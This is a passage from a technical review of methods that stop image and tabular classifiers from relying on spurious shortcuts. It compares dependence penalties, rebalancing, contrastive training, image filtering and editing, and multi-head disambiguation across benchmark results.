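2. From each distance, subtract the average for image i and the average for image j, then add the overall average. Call the result Aᵢⱼ.
3. Do the same for the v features to get Bᵢⱼ.
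4. Calculate dCov(u,v) = √[(1/N²) Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ], summed over all pairs.
5. Divide to get dCor(u,v) = dCov(u,v) / √[dCov(u,u) dCov(v,v)].

Distance correlation lies between 0 and 1, and its population value is zero only when u and v are independent. It is 0.67 for the earlier feature whose absolute value determines colour, even though that feature's ordinary correlation with colour is zero. Unlike MINE, it doesn't need a second network.

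On the radiographs, though, the distance-correlation penalty barely helped until Müller and Berens added rebalancing. A calculation for the two-feature example suggests a reason. Ideally, one set of features records only the target and the other only the attribute. For two balanced binary variables, distance correlation equals the size of the ordinary correlation, 2r − 1, so at r = 0.95 these ideal features score 0.9. If both sets recorded the attribute, they would score 1. The penalty is therefore only 10 percent lower for the best outcome than for one of the worst. Mutual information is 29 percent lower, at 0.71 bits compared with one bit. After full rebalancing, the ideal features score zero on both measures. Mutual information's larger gap before rebalancing may partly explain why MINE needed rebalancing less, but the benchmark did not test this.

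Maximum mean discrepancy has a more basic problem, which is that it compares distributions instead of measuring dependence. It uses a kernel k, a function that is large when two feature vectors are close together, and in this benchmark the penalty is

average k(uᵢ,uⱼ) + average k(vᵢ,vⱼ) − 2 × average k(uᵢ,vⱼ).

The first two averages cover all pairs of different images, and the third covers every combination of a u vector and a v vector. Shuffling the v vectors among the images would leave all three averages unchanged. The formula therefore cannot detect dependence, which is determined entirely by which u goes with which v.

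The results fit this reading. With rebalancing and the penalty, the attribute could be recovered from the target features 98 percent of the time on the digits and 96 percent on the retinal scans, more often than after ordinary training. Müller and Berens suggest that kernel measures may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. But the formula alone can explain the poor separation, and the AUROC gains with rebalancing probably come mostly from the rebalancing. The same statistic could measure dependence if it compared real pairs (u,v) with shuffled pairs, as the HSIC penalty of Galstyan and colleagues does.

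### From 95 to 98 percent, and the cost of training

Müller and Berens then varied the share of bias-aligned images up to 98 percent and again tested on reversed data. On the digits, no method gained much over ordinary training when the share was below 85 percent. At 95 percent, most methods gained 5 to 10 points of AUROC, and at 98 percent the best gained 25 to 30. On the retinal scans, the best methods gained 40 to 50 points at 98 percent. MINE, rebalancing, and distance correlation with rebalancing were among the best on both datasets.

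These figures are differences from ordinary training, which gets worse as the correlation grows. AUROC cannot exceed 100, so a gain of 40 points on the retinal scans means that ordinary training had fallen to 60 or below, compared with 74 at 95 percent. The growing gains therefore show that the best methods declined more slowly than ordinary training, not that a stronger correlation makes a penalty work better.

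The adversary was less reliable. On the radiographs, its performance got worse when more than 90 percent of the images were bias-aligned, but with rebalancing it stayed stable up to 98 percent. On the retinal scans, it was competitive at 95 percent but not at 98. So whether a method fails depends on the images as well as on the strength of the correlation.

MINE's reliability required a lot of computation because the estimator trained on many further batches after each update to the encoder. The table gives the minutes each method took to converge on the same kind of graphics card.

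| Method | Digits | Chest | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Rebalancing | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Adversary | 10 | 19 | 11 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| MINE | 501 | 52 | 76 |
| MINE, rebalanced | 103 | 23 | 63 |

For a single medical classifier, 52 minutes is no obstacle. The time matters more when developers have to train a network many times to choose λ. Distance correlation with rebalancing gave similar results with much less computation.

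### The 2024 pilot

*Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024) used the same digits and radiographs, again with 95 percent of the training images bias-aligned, but trained a larger network on the radiographs. On reversed radiographs, AUROC was 45.8 with ordinary training, 53.4 with distance correlation, 67.4 with an adversary, 79.8 with rebalancing and 87.7 with MINE. The ranking is the same as in the 2026 study, but MINE led rebalancing by eight points instead of one. The two studies share data and several researchers, so this is not an independent replication.

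The pilot also tested held-out images that kept the training correlation, and on the radiographs among them MINE lowered AUROC from 98.5 to 93.8. Someone who compared the two networks only on such images would choose ordinary training, and would lose 42 points if the correlation reversed.

The pilot's digit results show a sign of the overcorrection that a marginal penalty can cause. With MINE, accuracy was 91.6 percent when digit and stroke thickness were unrelated and 94.2 percent when their correlation was reversed. Every other method did worse on the reversed images. If accuracy for each combination of digit and thickness was the same in both tests, MINE's network was right on about 94.5 percent of conflicting images and 88.7 percent of aligned ones. This would happen if the network treated thick strokes as slight evidence against the digits they usually accompanied. The evidence is weak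 because the pattern did not appear on the radiographs and the pilot does not report the spread between runs.

### Contrastive training at 99.9 percent

Some methods work with far fewer conflicting examples. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) applied *Correct-N-Contrast* to digits grouped into five classes, each with one usual colour. The method has no mutual information penalty and needs no attribute labels. It first trains a network in the ordinary way, with strong regularisation so that the network learns the shortcut without memorising the exceptions. It then uses that network's predictions to estimate roughly each image's colour.

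The method then trains a second network contrastively. It pulls each image's features towards those of same-class images for which the first network made a different prediction. It pushes them away from those of images in other classes for which the first network made the same prediction. The aim is similar to BiasCon's, but the method uses inferred attributes instead of labelled ones.

When 99.5 percent of the training images were bias-aligned, Zhang and colleagues' method reached 77.4 percent accuracy on the worst combination of class and colour. Ordinary training scored 0.0 percent, as did Learning from Failure, which also starts from a biased network. Group DRO, which had the true colour labels, scored 78.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues also raised the share of aligned images to 99.9 percent and compared their method with ordinary training and a method that retrains on a first network's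 mistakes. Only their method produced features with more estimated information about the class than about the colour.

They also proved a bound that helps to show what such methods need. For any class, the loss on the worst group exceeds the average loss by at most

B C₁ L + C₂ √[8 log(G/δ) / n].

Here L is the largest average distance between the features of two groups in the class, B limits the size of the final layer's weights, and C₁ limits how fast the loss can change. C₂ is the largest possible loss, G is the number of groups in the class, and n is the size of the smallest group. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. With five groups and δ = 0.05, the second term alone exceeds the largest possible loss unless every group has at least 37 images. If all 60,000 MNIST training images were used at 99.9 percent alignment, each conflicting combination would have about three images. The method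 therefore worked in conditions where its theory gives no guarantee. But both the theory and the method assume that every group has at least one example, which is false under extreme bias.

Good worst-group accuracy did not require low dependence on the attribute. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with one that only drew same-class images together. Estimated information about the background rose more than a hundredfold, but worst-group accuracy went from 88.5 to 88.9 percent. Average accuracy fell from 90.9 to 82.3 percent.

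### Why these results differ from the failures

Arranged by the share of bias-conflicting training examples, the main experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

| Experiment | Conflicting share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, hair colour and sex | 0% | No method helps |
| Kim and colleagues, animals and faces | 0% | Gains of 6 to 21 points on reversed images |
| Zhang and colleagues, coloured digits | 0.1–0.5% | Large gains |
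| Li and colleagues, hair colour and sex | 0.6–1.5% | Methods begin to beat ordinary training |
| Müller and Berens, digits and medical images | 2–5% | Large gains for the best methods |

The number of images in which the shortcut conflicts with the label explains most of the difference between the results of Li and colleagues and those of Müller and Berens. The strongest correlation in the medical benchmark was 98 percent alignment, where H(Y|A) is 0.10 nats. On CelebA, the methods began to fail at values between 0.02 and 0.064 nats, which the benchmark never reached. Li and colleagues' data support this explanation, because the same methods failed without conflicting images and recovered when enough were added.

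It is less clear whether the share or the number of conflicting images matters more. The pilot's radiograph training set had 1,092 conflicting images among 21,892, while EnD failed on CelebA with about 1,110 among roughly 91,000. The smaller share, which leaves fewer conflicting images in each batch, could explain the different results, but the methods and tasks also differed.

Müller and Berens justify their choice of 95 percent by citing the COVID-19 radiographs, where nearly all positive images came from one source. But in the dataset that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt, the source completely determined the diagnosis. Success with 2 to 5 percent of exceptions is no evidence that a penalty would work on that dataset, which has none.

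Pretraining is the most plausible explanation for the gains that Kim and colleagues obtained with no exceptions to the shortcut in the training data. At r = 1 the objective does not favour either feature, so the starting weights can determine which one the network uses. A network pretrained on ImageNet has learned to tell many breeds of dog and cat apart. If a penalty then makes colour harder to use, the network can use what it has learned to recognise species instead. Alvi and colleagues, who also reported gains under extreme bias, used pretrained features too. Kim and colleagues did not report the same experiment with random starting weights, so this explanation remains untested. It cannot account for the medical results, because those networks were not pretrained.

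**The choice of penalised attribute** may also have helped with the animal images. Kim and colleagues penalised the features for revealing an image's pixel colours, rather than whether the animal was bright or dark. To get these colours, they shrank each image and divided the values in each colour channel into eight levels. Pixel colours vary greatly among bright dogs. As with the digits that had two colours each, the penalty therefore favours species over detailed colour, but not over a feature that records only "bright" or "dark".

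In practice, it may be hard for a network to keep overall brightness while discarding the colours of individual pixels. Training the same network with a penalty on only the bright or dark label would test this, but Kim and colleagues did not report that experiment. Their experiments on faces provide some evidence that detailed attributes are not essential. When they swapped the roles of age and gender, predicting age and penalising gender, accuracy on reversed faces rose from 54.3 to 65.3 percent, although gender has no finer detail to penalise.

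Partial independence reconciles these results with the theory. At r = 0.95, a classifier whose predictions are exactly independent of the attribute on the training distribution can reach at most 76 percent accuracy on data where attribute and target are unrelated. On such data in the medical benchmark, a nearest-neighbour classifier using MINE's target features correctly classified 90 percent of digits, 80 percent of radiographs and 91 percent of retinal scans. If the test images resemble the training images apart from the correlation, those features cannot have been independent of the attribute in training.

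They had nevertheless lost nearly all the information about the attribute that was not due to the target, which is better for robustness. This explains how the penalty could succeed without violating any bound, but not why other penalties failed, since the networks in those experiments also retained information about the attribute.

Tuning could explain part of the difference, but no experiment isolates its effect. Müller and Berens chose settings separately for each dataset and method, while Li and colleagues took theirs from the original papers. The medical benchmark also used only four features per image and updated the MINE estimator far more often than the encoder. Both choices should make dependence easier to detect, and Ragonesi and colleagues had found that MINE worked best under such conditions. A direct test would be to train MINE this way on a version of CelebA where fewer than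 1 percent of images conflict with the shortcut.

How hard each feature is to learn also matters. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that reliance on a shortcut depends on three things: how often the attribute and target occur together, how easily a network can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the target. I(Y;A) and H(Y|A) measure only the first. For example, if random noise replaces the backgrounds in Waterbirds, a network can no longer use them, and if noise covers the birds instead, the network has little other than the background to use. I(Y;A) is the same in both cases as in the original dataset.

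The medical benchmark supports this argument. I(Y;A) was 0.71 bits in all three training sets, yet ordinary training scored 88 on reversed digits, 74 on reversed retinal scans and 46 on reversed radiographs. Sex was the hardest of the three attributes to predict, but pleural effusion was also the hardest target, which may be why the radiograph network relied so heavily on sex. A digit classifier and a radiograph classifier can therefore fail at very different bias strengths. Measuring how much this contributed to the disagreement between studies would require varying the difficulty of the features while holding the correlation and the method fixed.

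Bell and colleagues propose a measure that depends on the network as well as the data. They train one network normally and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. Their measure, K, is the logarithm of how much more probable the second network makes the correct labels in the worst test group. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different settings. As intended, adding noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds lowered K and adding noise to the birds raised it.

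K is useful for comparing datasets that contain some examples that conflict with the shortcut, but it fails under extreme bias. If there are no conflicting examples and the two classes are equally common, the training data has only two groups, and they are the same size. All the weights are then equal and both networks train the same way, so K is about zero even though the shortcut predicts every training label.

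## Using data in which attribute and label vary separately

No statistic computed from a fully biased training set can identify the shortcut, because nothing in the set distinguishes it from the intended feature. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*. Suppose a training set contains only waterbirds on water, labelled 0, and landbirds on land, labelled 1. If the task changes from classifying birds to classifying backgrounds, every image and label stays the same, but the background becomes the intended feature and the bird becomes the shortcut.

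A training procedure that receives only these images and labels will treat the two tasks identically. The resulting network's answer for a waterbird on land will therefore be wrong for one of the tasks. Attribute labels don't help unless they record finer detail than the target labels, because otherwise the two sets of labels are identical. A penalty would then train the network to predict and hide the same labels. The information needed to distinguish the tasks has to come from elsewhere, such as other images or knowledge of what the label means.

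### The necessary condition

Li and colleagues express this as a condition on distributions. Let p be the joint distribution of images, targets and attributes in the training data. A "Universal distribution" q is a joint distribution of the same three variables with two properties:

- Images, targets and attributes each have the same distribution under q as under p.
- H(Y|A) is above zero under q.

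They use their upper bound on label information to prove that a method can minimise I(Z;A) and maximise I(Z;Y) at the same time only if such a q exists.

Taken literally, the condition excludes almost nothing. In the two-feature example, we could choose each image's class label with one coin toss and its colour label with another. The labels would be meaningless, but they would satisfy both requirements, with H(Y|A) equal to one bit. If the labels must be correct, the condition is impossible to meet, because each image's shape and colour determine its labels. Any q with the same mix of images then has the same relationship between class and colour, and H(Y|A) stays at zero. A useful q must include images that the training data lack, such as red images of a class that is always blue in training.

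Li and colleagues also describe the condition informally, as knowing that the target and the attribute are different concepts and that some distribution separates them. Almost any two concepts meet this condition, including hair colour and sex, or a disease and the hospital that took the image. But to train a network, developers need samples in which the two vary separately, not just the knowledge that such a distribution exists.

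Samples in which attribute and label vary separately may come with both target and attribute labels, with attribute labels only, or with neither. Existing penalties can use samples with both labels directly. Li and colleagues designed their method for samples with attribute labels only. They argue that there are few protected attributes but many possible targets, and that pretrained classifiers can often supply attribute labels such as sex.

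### How SABAF filters an image

The method, SABAF, turns each image into a similar image that should no longer reveal the attribute. Training the filter involves several networks:

1. An encoder turns the image into a code z.
2. A decoder receives z and the attribute value a, and learns to reconstruct the image pixel by pixel.
3. MINE estimates I(z;A), and the encoder learns to lower it. The decoder then has to get the attribute from a instead of from z.
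4. The decoder also produces a filtered image from z and a neutral value a′, which is the same for every image. For digits, a′ is one fixed colour. For sex, it is a probability of one half for each value.
5. Another network learns to predict the attribute from reconstructed images. The decoder learns to make that prediction match a for the reconstruction and a′ for the filtered image.
6. A critic compares filtered images with originals, and the filter learns to make the two sets hard to tell apart.

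Developers then freeze the filter, apply it to the biased training set and train an ordinary classifier on the result. The filter never uses the target, so one filter can serve many tasks.

The two-feature example suggests why the filter needs outside images. At r = 1, the decoder can infer shape from the colour value. The encoder can therefore leave the shape's class out of z, which lowers the penalty without making reconstruction worse, but the neutral value then erases shape along with colour. If the developers add an equal number of images with random colours, the decoder can no longer reliably infer shape from colour. The mutual information between shape and colour falls from one bit to 0.19 bits in the combined data, so keeping shape in z adds much less to the penalty.

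### Results under extreme bias

For CelebA, Li and colleagues tried two sources of outside images: FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs, and randomly generated faces. For Adult, they used the original training records with the incomes removed. The table gives percentage accuracy on bias-conflicting examples.

| Training | Outside data | CelebA, blond hair | CelebA, average of 23 targets | Adult, income |
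|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 33.9 | 21.5 | 1.2 |
| SABAF | None | 32.2 | 22.5 | 0.6 |
| SABAF | FFHQ | 47.2 | 35.0 | – |
| SABAF | Generated faces | 48.1 | 36.3 | – |
| SABAF | Original records | – | – | 57.6 |

Without outside data, SABAF did no better than ordinary training. Adding outside faces raised its accuracy on conflicting images by about 14 points to 48.1 percent, which is still below the 50 percent expected from guessing. On aligned images, the same classifier was right about 95 percent of the time, so it still relied heavily on sex.

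Incomplete filtering is a likely reason. In a test with the original CelebA data, a new classifier still identified sex correctly in 84.7 percent of filtered images, compared with 98.3 percent of unfiltered ones. Dropping the reconstruction loss lowered the 84.7 percent to 70.9, but it also lowered average accuracy on the 23 targets from 81.6 to 43.8 percent. Under extreme bias, any remaining trace of sex helps to predict the training labels, so the target classifier can reduce its training loss by using it.

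The gain on Adult is much larger, but the outside data were close to ideal. They came from the same survey as the training data, and Li and colleagues had balanced them so that sex carried no information about income. Few developers would have such records without knowing the incomes.

SABAF's performance also depends on how biased the outside data is. On digits with no colour variation, Li and colleagues made colour increasingly predictive of the label in the outside images too. SABAF kept its advantage over ordinary training only when the bias in those images was moderately below extreme. They list this sensitivity as a limitation and suspect that FFHQ shares some of CelebA's bias.

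Another experiment in the same paper used unlabelled outside faces. An encoder learned to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. A small classifier then learned hair colour from the biased training set, using the frozen encoder's features. Accuracy on conflicting images was 32.6 percent without outside faces, 42.8 percent with FFHQ and 44.2 percent with generated faces. This encoder was not trained to remove information about sex, so much of SABAF's improvement may come from seeing more varied faces.

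### Giving the other methods pseudo-labels

The older methods need target labels, so they could not use the outside data, which made the comparison uneven. To address this, Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the fully biased data, used its predictions as target labels (pseudo-labels) for the outside examples, and gave every method the combined set. For CelebA, the outside examples were the FFHQ faces. The table again gives percentage accuracy on conflicting examples.

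| Method | CelebA, blond hair | Adult, income |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | 40.6 | 46.8 |
| Domain-independent training | 46.9 | 54.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 45.5 | 51.3 |
| EnD | 42.9 | 56.8 |
| CSAD | 46.5 | 56.8 |
| Bias-contrastive learning | 46.9 | 57.5 |
| SABAF | 48.7 | 60.6 |

SABAF still performed best, but by only two or three points, so most of its earlier advantage under extreme bias came from access to the outside data.

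Pseudo-labels can help only if the first classifier has learned something about the intended feature. If it used colour alone in the two-feature example, it would label every new image by colour, and the combined data would still have r = 1. On CelebA, the first classifier got about a third of the conflicting images right, so some of its labels probably broke the correlation. When Li and colleagues took the labels from a classifier trained on the original CelebA data, the older methods reached 45 to 50 percent and SABAF reached 52.7 percent. But that classifier had learned from labelled conflicting images, which a fully biased dataset doesn't contain.

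The Adult results are harder to explain. All the added records were conflicting, and the first classifier classified only about 1 percent of such records correctly, so nearly all the pseudo-labels should have matched the label that sex predicts. Training on them should have reinforced the shortcut, yet every method improved by at least 20 points. These figures need independent confirmation.

### Rebalancing a few conflicting examples

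When the training data contain some conflicting examples, the simplest remedy is to use them more often. This rebalancing worked well for Müller and Berens at 95 to 98 percent alignment, but it requires labels for both variables and at least one example of every combination.

The remedy weakens before the conflicting examples run out. With 10,000 images at r = 0.99, each of the 100 conflicting images has to appear 99 times as often as an aligned one to balance the data. At r = 0.999, each of the ten conflicting images has to appear 999 times as often, and a network could memorise them without learning shape.

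Liu and colleagues compared several methods on two versions of Waterbirds, one in which the background matched the bird type in 95 percent of images and one in which it always matched. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3 percent in the first version to 56.4 percent in the second with simple reweighting, and from 87.2 to 56.5 percent with Group DRO. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups fell from 89.7 to 48.2 percent, close to the 46.4 percent from ordinary training.

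Newer methods can share this dependence even when they need no attribute labels. The problem setting in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) allows an attribute value that dominates one class to appear in a minority of another class's images. If two images from different classes have the same attribute value, one is then always aligned with the bias and the other conflicts with it. Under extreme bias, no two classes share an attribute value, so no such pair exists.

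### Generating images with the attribute flipped

Image generators can create the missing combinations. If a perfect editor added a copy of every image in the two-feature example with the other colour and the same shape, r would fall from 1 to 0.5. The difficulty is identifying which features to change and which to keep.

Editors trained on the biased data cannot learn this, because they have no examples of the missing combinations. The four generative methods that Li and colleagues tested on blond hair also failed on heavy makeup. Without conflicting training images, they scored 29.6 to 30.9 percent on conflicting test images, compared with 30.1 percent for ordinary training.

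Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, use editors that have already learned from other data. Their method needs no attribute labels and works in three stages:

1. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, lists keywords for each training image. For each class, the method keeps the keywords that make the class more likely and selects the one with the highest mutual information with it. It excludes keywords that name the class itself.
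2. A text-guided editor makes two new versions of each image. One changes the suspected shortcut, for example by turning a young woman into a young man. The other changes the target, for example by turning her into an old woman.
3. An ordinary classifier trains on the original and edited images together.

Seo, Park and colleagues report that the method stayed robust even when every original image was aligned. With two classes and perfect edits, the combined data would contain two conflicting images for every aligned one. The shortcut would then weakly predict the wrong class and carry only 0.08 bits of information about the target, compared with one bit in the original images.

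The selection rule can choose the wrong feature, though. When the classes are "young" and "old", it might pick the keyword "wrinkles", which is a legitimate sign of age. Mutual information does not distinguish such signs from shortcuts, and excluding the class name handles only the most obvious case.

The editor can also introduce correlations from its own training data. According to *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), text-guided editors use these correlations to infer how features relate, so even a minor edit can cause spurious changes. If an editor darkened a blond woman's hair while making her look male, the new image would be labeled "blond" but show dark hair. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) reports that slow generation and poor image quality have also historically limited this kind of augmentation.

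### Separating two classifiers with unlabelled data

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, accept that biased data support more than one classifier, and train several at once. Their method, DivDis, needs unlabelled images in which the shortcut does not determine the target. One network produces shared features for two or more final classifiers, called heads. Training minimises

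Σ loss(headᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(Ŷᵢ;Ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σ KL(p(Ŷᵢ) ‖ p(Y)).

The first term trains every head to fit the labelled data. The second lowers the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data. The third keeps the proportions of labels each head predicts close to expected proportions, so that a head cannot minimize the second term by predicting the same label for every input.

At r = 1, a shape head and a colour head make the same predictions on the training images. On unlabelled images with random colours, their predictions are independent, so the second term is zero. Two colour heads would have one bit of mutual information. A colour head and a head that always predicted the opposite would also have one bit, which is why Lee and colleagues penalise mutual information instead of rewarding disagreement.

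A developer then has to choose a head. In DivDis, the developer gets labels for the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the more accurate head. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, although one was enough in a simple image task. The developer can also look at which parts of a training image influence each head, to see whether it responds to the bird or to the background.

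They tested DivDis on datasets from which they had removed all the conflicting training examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Target and shortcut | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird type and background | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA: open mouth and lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA: attractiveness and smiling | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
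| MNLI: sentence relation and negation | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

Only DivDis had unlabelled examples from the missing groups, so the table mainly shows the value of that extra data. In a fairer comparison, two other methods also received labelled target images, and DivDis did better with 4 labels than either of them did with 128. On real chest radiographs, where a drain often means that doctors are already treating a collapsed lung, the gain was small, with AUROC among patients without a drain rising from 0.717 to 0.737.

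Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that DivDis depends heavily on the mix of unlabelled data. It worked best when the shortcut was right for half of the unlabelled images. A related method, D-BAT, which makes the classifiers disagree on every unlabelled image, worked best when the shortcut was always wrong. With other mixes, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and for both methods it should fall to chance as the shortcut becomes right for every unlabelled image.

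DivDis has the same problem as a marginal penalty. If 90 percent of the unlabelled images are aligned, correct shape and colour heads share 0.53 bits of mutual information, so the objective penalises the pair of heads it is meant to find. Developers cannot measure that percentage without labels. For the pooled COVID-19 radiographs, they might instead look for unlabelled images from a hospital that saw both infected and uninfected patients, though those images could contain other shortcuts.

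Even with suitable data, independence does not identify the intended feature. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for n unlabelled examples, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers of which any two agree on at most half the examples and none is right on more than half. In practice, the network's inductive biases determine which alternative it finds. Using the second-best pretrained network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and adding heads did not restore it.

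### Using the meaning of the label

Liu and colleagues' method, SupER, supplies the missing information in words, using a superclass, a broader category that covers all the labels. In the thought experiment, the superclass is "bird" for one task and "background" for the other, which distinguishes the two tasks even though their data are identical.

SupER gives the word "bird" to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and gets a map of the image regions that CLIP associates with birds. A second network splits its features into a relevant part and an irrelevant part, each with its own classifier. Training makes the regions that influence the relevant classifier match CLIP's map, and the regions that influence the irrelevant classifier match the rest of the image. At test time, SupER uses only the relevant classifier.

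On Waterbirds with no conflicting images, SupER reached 79.7 percent worst-group accuracy, and the next best method reached 62.1 percent. Ordinary training on images with the backgrounds removed reached 83.0 percent, so SupER achieved most of the possible improvement. When the background matched the label in 95 percent of training images, SupER scored 84.4 percent, and several methods that use conflicting examples did better. SupER's result without conflicting images is not directly comparable with that of DivDis, because ordinary training scored 46.4 percent in this study and 7.0 percent in Lee and colleagues' study, although both used only the two aligned groups.

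The method assumes that the superclass covers the intended feature but not the shortcut, and that the two occupy different parts of the image. This suits birds and backgrounds, but not coloured digits, where shape and colour occupy the same pixels, or hair colour and sex, which both belong to the person in the photograph. SupER also spreads its reliance across all the relevant features that predict the label, so it could still use a shortcut within the object itself, such as the colour of a dog's fur.

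Its results also depend on the wording and number of prompts. In a set of dog-classification tasks, changing the superclass from "dog" to "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 4.8 points. Using five prompts instead of one lowered it by 2.4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest this second drop may occur because averaging several maps combines their errors.
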